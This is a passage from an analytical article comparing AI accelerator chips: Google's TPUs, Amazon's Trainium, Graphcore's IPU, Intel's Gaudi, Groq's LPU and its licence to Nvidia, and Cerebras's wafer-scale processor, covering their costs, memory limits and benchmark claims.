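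Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed and costs Amazon about $4,000, by Epoch AI's estimate. A startup would struggle to sell a slower chip at a margin like Nvidia's, but Amazon can pass part of the saving on to its cloud customers.

### Separating design from margin

Google's and Amazon's chips appear to offer far more performance per dollar than Nvidia's in a study by Epoch AI. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI scores Google's TPU v6e at 5.88, Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.38 and Nvidia's GB300 at 2.33, where 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Part of the gap is Nvidia's margin, because the study compares Nvidia's selling prices with Google's and Amazon's own costs.

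Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, a chip company, turns it into a detailed physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. The price Google pays therefore includes a margin for Broadcom but none for Google, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes a large margin for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and assumes a gross margin of 75% to 80% to estimate the selling price from that cost.

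Gross margin is the part of the price left after production costs, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 75%, Nvidia charges four times its production cost. Suppose Google's and Amazon's partners keep 50%, an illustrative figure, and so charge twice their cost. The difference in margins alone then makes the TPU and Trainium look twice as cheap:

gain from margin = (1 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 2

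Dividing Epoch AI's ratios by two gives the advantage at production cost, which is the part that comes from the chip's design and manufacture.

| Compared with | TPU v6e, Epoch AI's prices | TPU v6e, production cost | Trainium2, Epoch AI's prices | Trainium2, production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5.9× | 2.9× | 4.4× | 2.2× |
| GB200 | 3.3× | 1.7× | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| GB300 | 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× | 0.9× |

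The GB200 is the best match for the TPU v6e because the two began shipping within a few months of each other in 2024. Nvidia's margin accounts for a factor of 2 in the TPU's 3.3-fold advantage, and the chip itself accounts for about 1.7. If Nvidia's margin is 80%, the chip's factor falls to 1.3. It would fall to about 1.2 at the 83% margin implied by Epoch AI's figures, in which a GPU that costs $6,400 to produce sells for about $37,000 in a GB200 system, though that selling price probably includes some server parts.

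The partners' margin matters as much. If it were 30% and Nvidia's were 75%, the TPU's advantage over the GB200 at production cost would also be about 1.2. The comparison with the GB300 somewhat favors Nvidia, because the GB300's score depends on its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit work, the GB300's score would be about 1.55, and the advantages over it at production cost would rise to 1.9 for the TPU v6e and 1.4 for Trainium2.

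Unlike performance per dollar, performance per watt is not affected by the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI's sales data list the TPU v6e at 0.93 H100-equivalents and 380 watts, which gives it 1.7 times the H100's peak performance per watt. That is about the same as the B200, if the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100. Trainium2, at 0.67 H100-equivalents and 500 watts, has 6% lower peak performance per watt than the H100, which came out more than a year earlier. Trainium2's high performance per dollar therefore comes almost entirely from its low price. The TPU v6e is also an efficient design, though no more efficient than the Nvidia GPUs of its own time.

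Google and Amazon still save money by not paying Nvidia's margin, but a company can stop paying it only once, whereas chip design can improve with every generation. Google and Amazon must also pay their own designers and programmers, a cost that Epoch AI's chip prices leave out. A billion dollars a year of such work adds about $330 to the cost of each chip if a company makes three million a year, but $10,000 if it makes 100,000. Few startups have come close to making enough chips for this cost to be small.

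Nvidia can also respond by lowering its prices, so rival chips can make computing cheaper even for companies that never use them. SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware before it used any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch. A 30% discount would raise performance per dollar by 43%, and a supplier that started with a gross margin of 75% would still have a margin of 64%.

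### How far the chips have spread

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the chips' combined peak speed doubled.

Most of the longer-term growth came from faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 609,000 TPUs in the last quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of 283,000 H100s. Less than two years later, quarterly deliveries had about 30% more chips and seven times the computing power, because the average TPU had gone from about half the computing power of an H100 to 2.5 times as much.

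Trainium volumes are harder to estimate, and Epoch AI describes its estimates for Amazon as the least certain in its database. In one version of its data, Trainium2 shipments in 2024 and 2025 exceed two million, but the spending figures in its price study imply about 1.4 million chips at $4,000 each. Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, so a single customer uses a large share of the total.

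Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out through its cloud. In the second quarter of 2026 it began recording revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' data centres, as 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) reported. Google expected only a small share of these sales in 2026 and much more in 2027. By October, TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google had also released versions of two widely used inference programs that run PyTorch models on TPUs, mostly without rewriting the models. Both had previously needed Google's own framework, JAX, rather than PyTorch, the framework Meta created.

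Anthropic has made the largest known commitment to TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used its stock-market filing to add up about $400 billion of planned spending linked to TPUs, roughly half of all its computing commitments. This includes $161 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. The total is uncertain because another $114.5 billion, committed to Google Cloud, may pay partly for other things, and at least $125 billion is only Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend between 2028 and 2031. In April, City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

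Parekh cites a report by The Information that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, although it is introducing its own chip. Oracle will rent out Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. Google will charge these customers a margin, which will reduce their savings. Measured by peak speed, Google could sell the TPU v6e at a gross margin of up to 60% on what it pays Broadcom and still match the GB300's performance per dollar. The limit for Trainium2 would be 47%.

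Supply currently limits sales more than price does. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that analysts had cut their estimates of TPU production in 2026 from about four million to three million because TSMC lacked capacity for the advanced packaging that joins processors to HBM. They expected five to six million in 2027. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company allocates computing power first to its own frontier AI research, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers.

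## Graphcore and the first challengers

Graphcore was one of the first independent startups to try to sell AI accelerators to outside buyers, whereas Google and Amazon designed theirs for work they already had. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in Bristol in 2016, around the time Groq and Cerebras started. Graphcore called its chip an Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. The first version came out in 2018, the GC200 in 2020 and the Bow in 2022.

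### A thousand small processors

The first IPU consists of 1,216 "tiles", each with one core and 256 kilobytes of SRAM, the fast memory built into a chip. Apart from the cores' registers, the processor has no other memory, not even a shared cache or HBM. The SRAM totals only 304 megabytes, but all the cores can read their own tile's memory at once. For *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*, Jia, Tillman and colleagues (2019) tested the IPU for the trading firm Citadel on a system that Graphcore supplied. They measured a combined 30.7 terabytes per second, about 34 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's V100.

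The tiles work in repeated steps. Each tile first calculates with the data in its own memory. All the tiles then send one another the results they need, over an on-chip network called the exchange. When every tile has finished, the next step begins. The time for one step is therefore

step time = computation on the slowest tile + exchange + synchronisation

If one tile computes for 15 microseconds and the others for 10, the others are idle for a third of that phase. Graphcore's compiler, Poplar, has to divide a neural network evenly among the tiles and plan every transfer before the program starts.

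This planning can be slow. John, Nassyr and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Power*, tested a GC200 at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The compiler took nearly an hour to prepare ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and the chip then needed 10 to 15 minutes for one training pass over 1.28 million images. An hour matters little in a long training run, but a researcher who keeps changing the network may have to wait again after each change.

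### The work it suited

GPUs lose speed when different data need different operations, because their arithmetic units share instructions. Each tile in Graphcore's IPU can run six threads with separate programs, and it reads scattered data as quickly as data stored in order. The design therefore suited networks with many small or irregular operations, and training with small batches.

Grouped convolutions are image-recognition layers that split data into groups and process each one separately, which saves arithmetic but leaves many small calculations. On one such layer, Jia and colleagues found Graphcore's IPU 705 times as fast as Nvidia's V100. The V100 reached only about 0.03% of its peak on that layer, so Nvidia's software was probably handling these layers badly. On the ordinary layers of ResNet-50, the IPU ran at 0.6 to 6 times the V100's speed.

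The V100 was faster than the IPU at large matrix multiplications, however. The two chips had almost the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 125 trillion operations per second, but in practice the V100 reached 90 trillion and the IPU 58.9 trillion.

Early users also reported large gains. In *A Follow-the-Leader Strategy using Hierarchical Deep Neural Networks with Grouped Convolutions* (2020), a team that included Ford researchers trained two driving networks 3.8 and 7 times as fast on Graphcore's IPUs as on a GPU. But they compared two IPUs with one Titan X, a GPU from 2015, and used batches of eight images and one image, which leave most of a GPU idle.

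### The turn to large transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, changed what buyers needed. They spend most of their time on large, regular matrix multiplications, which Tensor Cores do well, and they became more capable as developers made them bigger. In December 2019, Jia and colleagues wrote that the 608 megabytes of memory on a two-chip Graphcore card would hold many of the models then in use. But the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released a month earlier, already needed 3 gigabytes for its 1.5 billion weights at 16 bits. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, which needed 350 gigabytes. Five A100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold those weights, but it would take 389 GC200s to fit them in on-chip memory, at 900 megabytes per chip.

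Training takes even more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because it keeps gradients and running averages as well as the weights. At that rate, 900 megabytes holds about 56 million weights, with no room left for intermediate results. In *DABench-LLM*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on the Bow, which has the same amount of on-chip memory. They added layers to a small language model until training failed, at ten layers and about 70 million weights. The chip reached up to 41% of its peak speed in their tests, which is respectable, but it was limited by memory.

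Graphcore spread large models over several chips, with a few layers on each. The later chips then have to wait for the earlier ones at the start of every batch. Four Bow chips shared 256 gigabytes of external memory, but this was far slower than the on-chip memory. Emani, Foreman and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators*, wrote that 256 of the chips could support GPT-3. Those chips have about 230 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, so a large part of the model would have to be stored in the slower external memory.

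Independent speed tests on language models conflict, and the most striking results on both sides fail a simple arithmetic check. Emani and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory reported that 16 Bow chips trained the largest GPT-2 faster than 64 A100s. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. To beat the A100 speeds listed in the paper, each Bow would have needed to perform more than 900 trillion operations per second, but its peak is about 344 trillion. Emani and colleagues warned that such systems were hard to compare fairly.

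John and colleagues reported the opposite. In their tests, four GC200s trained a GPT model with 117 million weights at no more than 193 tokens per second, while a single Nvidia GPU trained a model seven times as large at up to 47,505. The GC200 figure is about 0.01% of the four chips' peak speed, which suggests a mistake in the units or the set-up. Their ResNet-50 results are more believable. One GC200 processed about 1,890 images per second, and they called its energy efficiency "very promising" compared with GPUs.

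### Performance per dollar and MLPerf

Graphcore claimed a price advantage for the GC200 when it launched the chip. A box of four chips cost $32,450 and had a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's DGX A100, with eight GPUs, cost $199,000 and had a peak speed of about 2,500 trillion operations per second. Graphcore's box therefore had about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar, though its price did not include the host server it needed.

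Graphcore's advantage was smaller in the MLPerf benchmark. In the December 2021 training round, 16 GC200s trained ResNet-50 in 28.3 minutes, and a DGX A100 took 29.1. At launch prices, Graphcore's system delivered about 1.6 times the measured performance per dollar. This figure is rough because it doesn't account for Graphcore's host server or the larger memory of the Nvidia machine tested.

This was still a real gain, and the two chips were on sale at the same time. But ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights. On BERT, an early transformer with about 340 million, the Nvidia machine finished well ahead with half as many chips. Customers would soon spend most of their money on models hundreds of times larger than BERT.

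### Revenue and sale

Investors put about $700 million into Graphcore. They valued it at $1.7 billion in 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore to focus on AI*, and at $2.8 billion two years later. Its sales never justified these valuations. xpu.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024) gives revenue of $10 million in 2019 and less in the years after. In 2022 revenue fell by 46% to $2.7 million and the company made a pre-tax loss of $204 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*. That year's revenue was equivalent to sales of about 330 GC200 chips at their launch price.

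Graphcore cut a fifth of its staff, leaving 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea (insideHPC, *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore*, 2024). US export controls forced it out of China in 2023. That October it said it needed new capital "within months".

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns most of the chip designer Arm, bought Graphcore in July 2024. Neither company disclosed the price. *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (Shilov, 2024) cites reports of $400 million and $500 million, while Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at about $600 million. All of these figures are less than the total investors had put into Graphcore.

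SoftBank has kept Graphcore as a separate subsidiary and paid for it to grow again. Bloomberg reported that by November 2024 Graphcore was increasing its staff by 20%. In October 2025 the company announced an engineering centre in Bengaluru with 500 jobs, part of a plan to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years. Neither announcement included a new chip.

### Intel's two attempts

Intel had far more money than Graphcore and did little better. In August 2016 it bought Nervana, a Californian startup, for a reported $350 million or more. Later that year it promised to cut the time to train a neural network a hundredfold by 2020, compared with the fastest GPUs. Intel did not announce deliveries of Nervana chips for data centres until November 2019. A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli startup with a competing chip called Gaudi. Early in 2020 it stopped developing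 Nervana's training chip.

Gaudi did not have Graphcore's memory problem. Gaudi2, from 2022, had 96 gigabytes of HBM, more than Nvidia's A100 or H100. In Emani and colleagues' tests, the largest version of GPT-2 fit on one chip, and 64 chips trained it 66 times as fast as one. Gaudi2 could still run out of memory at inference, as it did in several *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) tests at batch sizes of 32 and 64, although the testers used none of the special settings that might have helped.

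Gaudi2 was also one of the few chips besides Nvidia's with an MLPerf result for training GPT-3. In June 2023, 384 of them finished the test in 312 minutes, while 512 H100s took 64 minutes, which made each H100 about 3.6 times as fast. Five months later, after Intel had added software support for 8-bit training, the same number of Gaudi2 chips needed only 154 minutes, a speed the hardware had been capable of for more than a year.

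Intel hoped to sell $500 million of Gaudi chips in 2024 but missed that target. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same year was $115 billion. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the shortfall on the change from Gaudi2 to Gaudi3 and on software that customers found hard to use. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the chip it had planned as Gaudi3's successor.

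### Why they fell short

Graphcore failed in large part because its chips had too little memory for large language models, just as those models became the main reason to buy accelerators. Gaudi had plenty of memory, so a shortage does not explain its failure.

Immature software affected both. In John and colleagues' tests, the same code could run on Nvidia and AMD chips, but Graphcore's chips needed a separate version. Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore* reports that HyperAI, a Dutch cloud company, thought in 2021 that Graphcore might be better than Nvidia. HyperAI could not get technical support, moved to Nvidia and sued Graphcore for breach of contract.

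Nvidia improved its chips so quickly that any delay hurt its challengers more. Graphcore's first chip matched the peak speed of Nvidia's V100, but each later one fell further behind the Nvidia chip of the same year.

| Year | Graphcore chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Graphcore's speed as a share of Nvidia's |
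|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First IPU | 125 | V100 | 125 | 100% |
| 2020 | GC200 | 250 | A100 | 312 | 80% |
| 2022 | Bow | 344 | H100 | 990 | 35% |

The Bow was a GC200 with a second piece of silicon that improved its power supply, which let it run at a higher clock speed. It had no more memory than the GC200 and was less than 40% faster, while Nvidia tripled the speed of its own chips.

Lack of capital looks more like a result of these problems than their cause. Graphcore blamed the wider economy for weak demand, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 41% in the year to January 2023. Intel could afford to keep going and still found few buyers. Running short of money did make things worse, since layoffs left Graphcore with fewer people to support its customers, and it had no product that could compete with the H100. Investors have since become more generous. Pattanaik (2026), in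 *UK AI chip start-up Fractile raises $720m at $7bn valuation*, reports that Fractile, another British company, raised about as much in a single round as Graphcore did in all its years as an independent company.

Jia and colleagues ran their tests about a year and a half after OpenAI's 2018 forecast, within the one to two years in which startups had promised large gains per watt. Per watt of rated power, Graphcore's chip did twice as much 32-bit matrix multiplication as the V100, but only 9% more in 16 bits, the format that mattered more for training. The GC200's peak 16-bit speed per watt was 7% higher than the A100's. Graphcore roughly kept to the promised schedule, but its large gains were in kinds of work that few customers paid for.

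## Groq's processor and Nvidia's licence of it

Groq also kept its models entirely in SRAM, but it linked hundreds of chips into one machine to overcome the memory shortage that hurt Graphcore. Jonathan Ross, who had helped start Google's TPU project, founded the company in 2016. Groq later named its chip the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the design and hired most of Groq's staff.

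### Scheduling every clock cycle

On most processors, the time a calculation takes varies because a cache may or may not hold the number the program needs next, and circuits called arbiters decide while the program runs which of two competing requests goes first. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) described a chip with no caches or arbiters, on which every instruction takes a known number of cycles. The compiler can therefore work out in advance where each piece of data will be at every moment.

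Groq divided the chip into vertical strips, each for one kind of work: storing data, multiplying matrices, simpler arithmetic or rearranging data. Data moves left or right across the strips one step per cycle, and the strips operate on it as it passes.

Suppose the chip has to add two lists of numbers, one stored ten steps from the adder and the other four steps away. If the memory itself adds no delay, the compiler schedules the first read for cycle 0, makes the second memory strip wait until cycle 6, and schedules the addition for cycle 10, when both lists arrive. The adder doesn't have to check whether its data is ready, and the result can go straight to the next strip without being written to memory.

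The compiler does this for 144 separate queues of instructions. The control circuits take up less than 3% of the chip, about the same share as in Google's first TPU. The queues synchronise once, when the program starts, whereas Graphcore's tiles wait for one another after every step.

Groq received its first chips from the factory in July 2019. One chip could classify 20,400 images per second with ResNet-50, processing one image at a time. Abts and colleagues reported that this was nearly four times the speed of leading GPUs and other accelerators at a batch size of one, where GPUs do worst. They also reported five times as many operations per transistor as Nvidia's V100, but they compared 8-bit arithmetic on Groq's chip with 16-bit arithmetic on the V100. Groq's chip has to combine two of its matrix arrays to handle 16-bit numbers, so comparing both chips at 16 bits would at least halve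 that gain.

### Hundreds of chips on one schedule

ResNet-50 fits on a single Groq chip, but large language models do not. In *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*, Abts, Kimmell and colleagues (2022) extended the compiler's schedule to the links between chips. A server holds eight chips, a rack holds nine servers, and the largest system would have 10,440 chips with more than two terabytes of SRAM.

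In an ordinary network, switches choose a path for each message as it arrives, and messages queue when a link is busy. Groq's compiler instead assigns every 320-byte piece of data a link and a departure time. The chips forward data for one another, so the system needs no separate switches. A chip also doesn't have to request data from another chip, because the sender's program already specifies when to send it.

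Each chip has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. Neighbouring chips therefore keep exchanging their counter values, and the program pauses from time to time to resynchronise the clocks. Resending a damaged message would disrupt the schedule, so the receiving chip corrects small errors itself. If it can't correct an error, the system repeats the whole calculation.

This method works best when all the traffic is known at compile time. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to schedule because the choice of experts depends on each token.

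### Chips for a 70-billion-parameter model

The first-generation chip has 220 mebibytes of SRAM, or 230.7 million bytes. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, with 70 billion 8-bit weights, therefore needs at least

70,000 MB ÷ 230.7 MB per chip = 303.4, or 304 chips

That is 38 servers, or a little over four racks, with almost no space left for instructions, intermediate results or the key-value caches of conversations. Groq used 576 chips for Meta's Llama 2 70B, according to The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* (2024). Those chips have 133 gigabytes of memory in total, less than two H100s. The weights would need 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so Groq must have stored at least some of them at lower precision.

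Groq's SRAM is much faster than HBM, though the margin depends on where bandwidth is measured. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives about 80 terabytes per second for each chip. The formula in Groq's 2020 paper gives 56 terabytes per second at 1 gigahertz. Only about 9 terabytes per second of weights can reach the matrix units at the chip's normal 900-megahertz clock. That is still nearly three times the H100's memory bandwidth, and Groq's system has hundreds of chips.

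### Cost and power at small and large batches

The table compares Groq's 576 chips with a server of eight H100s, using the 70-gigabyte model and 10,000-token conversations from the earlier batching example. The Groq figures are based on a speed of 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly what Groq reported. The H100 speeds are the maximum that memory bandwidth allows.

| | 576 Groq chips | Eight H100s |
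|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 133 GB | 640 GB |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 63 GB | 570 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 38 | 347 |
| Maximum rate of reading weights | 5,300 TB/s | 27 TB/s |
| Tokens per second for each user, when full | 300 | 42 |
| Total tokens per second, when full | 11,400 | 14,500 |

Both totals are optimistic. Real H100 servers fall well short of their ceiling, and the Groq figure assumes that instructions take up no memory and that all 38 users get full speed. Even so, the table shows that Groq's system trades memory for speed, reading weights 200 times as fast as the GPU server with only a fifth of the memory.

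Generating 300 tokens per second for one user requires reading 21 terabytes of weights per second, 0.4% of the Groq system's maximum. Groq therefore places successive layers of the model on different chips, so that different chips can work on different users' tokens at the same time. Even with 38 users, the system would use only 15% of its maximum reading rate, but it would not have enough memory for a 39th.

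The shortage of memory makes bulk work expensive. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, estimated that Groq paid less than $6,000 for each silicon wafer, compared with about $16,000 for a wafer made with the H100's more advanced process. Each H100 also needed about $1,150 of HBM. A wafer has room for roughly 73 Groq chips or 63 H100s, so before defects and packaging, a Groq chip cost about $80 and an H100 with its memory about $1,400.

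At those prices, the 576 Groq chips would cost about $47,000 to make and the eight H100s about $11,000. At full load, Groq's chips would cost more than five times as much for the same output, though each user would get seven times the speed. Patel and Nishball put the cost gap at about tenfold for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Groq's system also needed 144 ordinary processors, whereas a server with eight GPUs needs two.

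But GPUs have to run small batches to reply quickly. Patel and Nishball found that Groq's silicon cost less per token than an H100 system tuned for speed, once Groq could process three requests together.

A letter from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) quotes a claim on Groq's website that its chips are up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts Groq's energy use at 1 to 3 joules per token. At 300 tokens per second, that would be less than 2 watts for each of the 576 chips, so the figure must be for a system shared by many users.

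An H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses about 15 joules per token when it runs the same 70-gigabyte model for one user, but only 2.8 joules when it serves six users at once. The claimed tenfold gain is therefore plausible compared with a GPU serving one user, but not with one processing a large batch.

### Cheaper, or only faster?

Groq claimed that its system ran Llama 2 70B ten times as fast as Nvidia's at a tenth of the cost, which would be a hundredfold gain in performance per dollar. Ross said that a server with eight H100s produced 10 to 30 tokens per second at best. But such a server has enough memory bandwidth to produce about 380 tokens per second for one user at 8 bits, so Ross was describing either poorly tuned software or a server running a large batch.

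Tests of Groq's public service produced more modest but still impressive results. In February 2024, Patel and Nishball, citing data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that Groq served Mixtral up to four times as fast as other providers. Groq charged $0.27 per million tokens, less than a third of Mistral's own price.

Most of Groq's speed lead over other services came from how those services ran their GPUs. Patel and Nishball wrote that eight H100s could give each Mixtral user about 280 tokens per second, or up to about 420 with speculative decoding. Groq's headline speed that month was 500 tokens per second. Other providers chose larger batches and slower replies because they saw little demand for faster service at ten times the price.

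Groq's low price may not have reflected low costs. Patel and Nishball wrote that providers needed batches of at least 64 to make a profit on the unmodified Mixtral model, and asked whether Groq was subsidising its service to attract attention. The technical blog 01.me (2024), whose author had worked on a similar SRAM design at Microsoft, also doubted that Groq could compete on cost per token, because the chip's small memory limited the batch size.

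Zafar reported the opposite in *Groq's Inference Chips Are Beating NVIDIA's Blackwell by 5x on Cost*. An expert at Nebius, a cloud company, put Groq's cost at 5 to 10 cents per million tokens and Blackwell's at 25 cents, and said Groq was nearly twice as fast. The fivefold advantage in the title holds only if Groq's cost is 5 cents. These are one person's figures, and they are hard to check without knowing the model and the batch size.

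Part of the disagreement is about Nvidia's profit margin. Groq paid only production cost for the chips in its own cloud, while its rivals paid about $350,000 for an H100 server. Groq could therefore have had lower costs than some GPU clouds even with a less efficient design. The evidence supports Groq's claim to be faster, and probably its claim to be cheaper at high speeds, but not the claim that its chips produced tokens at ordinary, slower speeds more cheaply than well-run GPUs.

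### The December 2025 agreement

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross would join Nvidia, along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and continue to run its cloud service.

CNBC reported a price of $20 billion in cash, and neither company commented on it at the time, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs*. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) confirmed the approximate price and reported that about 90% of Groq's employees were expected to move to Nvidia. Most shareholders would receive about 85% of their money immediately and the rest during 2026.

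Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The difference may be pay for the staff who moved, which companies usually record separately. By late July, Nvidia still owed $986 million (Nvidia, 2026).

Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, about 15% of the price. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, an accounting category for value that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. Goodwill can include the value of a skilled team and the benefits of combining two businesses.

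### LPUs beside GPUs

Nvidia announced its first product with Groq's technology, the Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026. Each rack has 256 chips, and each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to daily.dev. A 70-gigabyte model now needs 140 chips instead of 304. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits would still need about eight racks if all its weights were in SRAM.

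The rack runs alongside the Vera Rubin NVL72, and the two split the work within each layer of the model. A layer first performs attention, which reads the key-value cache to relate the new token to earlier ones. It then multiplies the result by a large set of fixed weights, which many models divide into experts. Rubin GPUs process the prompt, hold the caches and perform attention, while the LPUs hold the fixed weights and do the multiplications that follow.

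This removes the main limit on Groq's original system, because the caches no longer take up SRAM. But intermediate results have to travel between the two racks at every layer, and GPUs don't run on a fixed schedule. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia put a reprogrammable chip between them to manage the difference in timing. Nvidia also splits the work into small batches so GPUs and LPUs can calculate at the same time. For speculative decoding, the LPUs can also produce the guesses that the GPUs then check.

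Nvidia projects that adding LPX to Vera Rubin will give up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters. According to daily.dev, the baseline is the older GB200 NVL72 at 400 tokens per second per user. In the DeepSeek R1 tests that SemiAnalysis compared, the GB200 could not reach 300 tokens per second per user, so Nvidia chose a speed at which the older system does extremely badly. Some of the gain also comes from the Rubin GPUs.

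The performance curves Nvidia showed at the Hot Chips conference in August are more informative. ServeTheHome reports that LPUs raised the highest speed per user by up to five times, but total throughput per watt fell as Nvidia moved more work to them. GPUs alone remained more efficient when users could accept slower replies. Groq's first chips had the same strengths and weaknesses.

Artificial Analysis has tested LPX with Gemma 4 31B, a small open model. Nvidia reported that the system produced 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, four times as many as the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome took to be a Cerebras system. Eight B200 GPUs, with 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth, could produce at most about 2,100 tokens per second on a 31-gigabyte model without speculative decoding. The result is strong evidence that LPX is fast, but Nvidia's announcement included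 no cost or energy figures for the test. The model also fits in one LPX rack, so the test is little evidence of how LPX would perform on the trillion-parameter models in Nvidia's claim.

Nvidia expects customers to pay much more for this speed. According to weijinresearch's *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can't Yet Solve*, Huang argued in March that prices could rise from a few dollars per million tokens at 50 tokens per second to $150 at 800 or more. The main customers would be AI agents. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) notes that 100 tokens per second feels fast to a human reader but would be very slow for agents that constantly exchange messages.

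LPX entered full production in August 2026, though Nvidia did not say how many racks it had shipped. Nebius is the first AI cloud to adopt it and is due to deploy it later in the year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)'s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* also lists CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as customers, but Nvidia's announcement names only Nebius as an adopter.

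### Wider use, less competition

Nvidia can probably spread Groq's design much further than Groq could have alone. Groq was still using its 2019 chip in 2024, and its customers had to choose between its system and GPUs. Nvidia sells the two together in its standard racks and has added LPU support to CUDA. The GPUs also supply the memory that Groq's chips lacked.

But buyers may not receive much of the gain. If an independent company would sell a chip at a 50% gross margin, and Nvidia halves the production cost but takes a 75% margin, the price is the same. A rival can also push down Nvidia's prices without selling many chips, as Google's TPUs appear to have done for OpenAI.

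Warren and Blumenthal cite a Reuters report that the agreement with Nvidia ended Groq's talks with OpenAI, and note that OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. They argue that Nvidia and Groq structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Other companies can still license Groq's technology, but the senators expect such a licence to lose value because most of the people who could improve the design now work for Nvidia.

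Groq's own business now also depends on Nvidia. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia buys the LPX chips from Groq while developing its own, and StorageReview reports that Groq expects to be one of the first users of the finished racks. In October 2026, former Groq engineers sued the company's board, alleging that the board handed Nvidia the chip and the team behind it and kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

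The price may still encourage investors to fund more chip startups, since Nvidia paid more than 30 times the highest reported price for Graphcore. It could also encourage founders to design chips that Nvidia would want to buy, rather than chips that could replace its GPUs. Soon after the deal, one person interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected more consolidation among AI infrastructure startups and found it hard to tell which ones had a real technical advantage.

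## Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

Cerebras, a Californian company, also keeps models in SRAM, but it puts 44 gigabytes on a single piece of silicon 21.5 centimetres square, as much as 190 of Groq's first chips hold. The chip is called the Wafer Scale Engine, and its third version, the WSE-3, came out in 2024 in a system called the CS-3. In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, which runs the same kind of wafer at twice the speed.

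### Why factories cut wafers into chips

A chip factory prints circuits on a round silicon wafer by projecting the same pattern onto one small rectangle after another. Each rectangle can cover at most 858 square millimetres, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a SemiAnalysis study by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026). A saw then cuts the wafer along the blank strips between the rectangles, and each piece becomes a chip.

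Cutting also limits the damage from defects. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is roughly

share of perfect chips = e^(−D × A)

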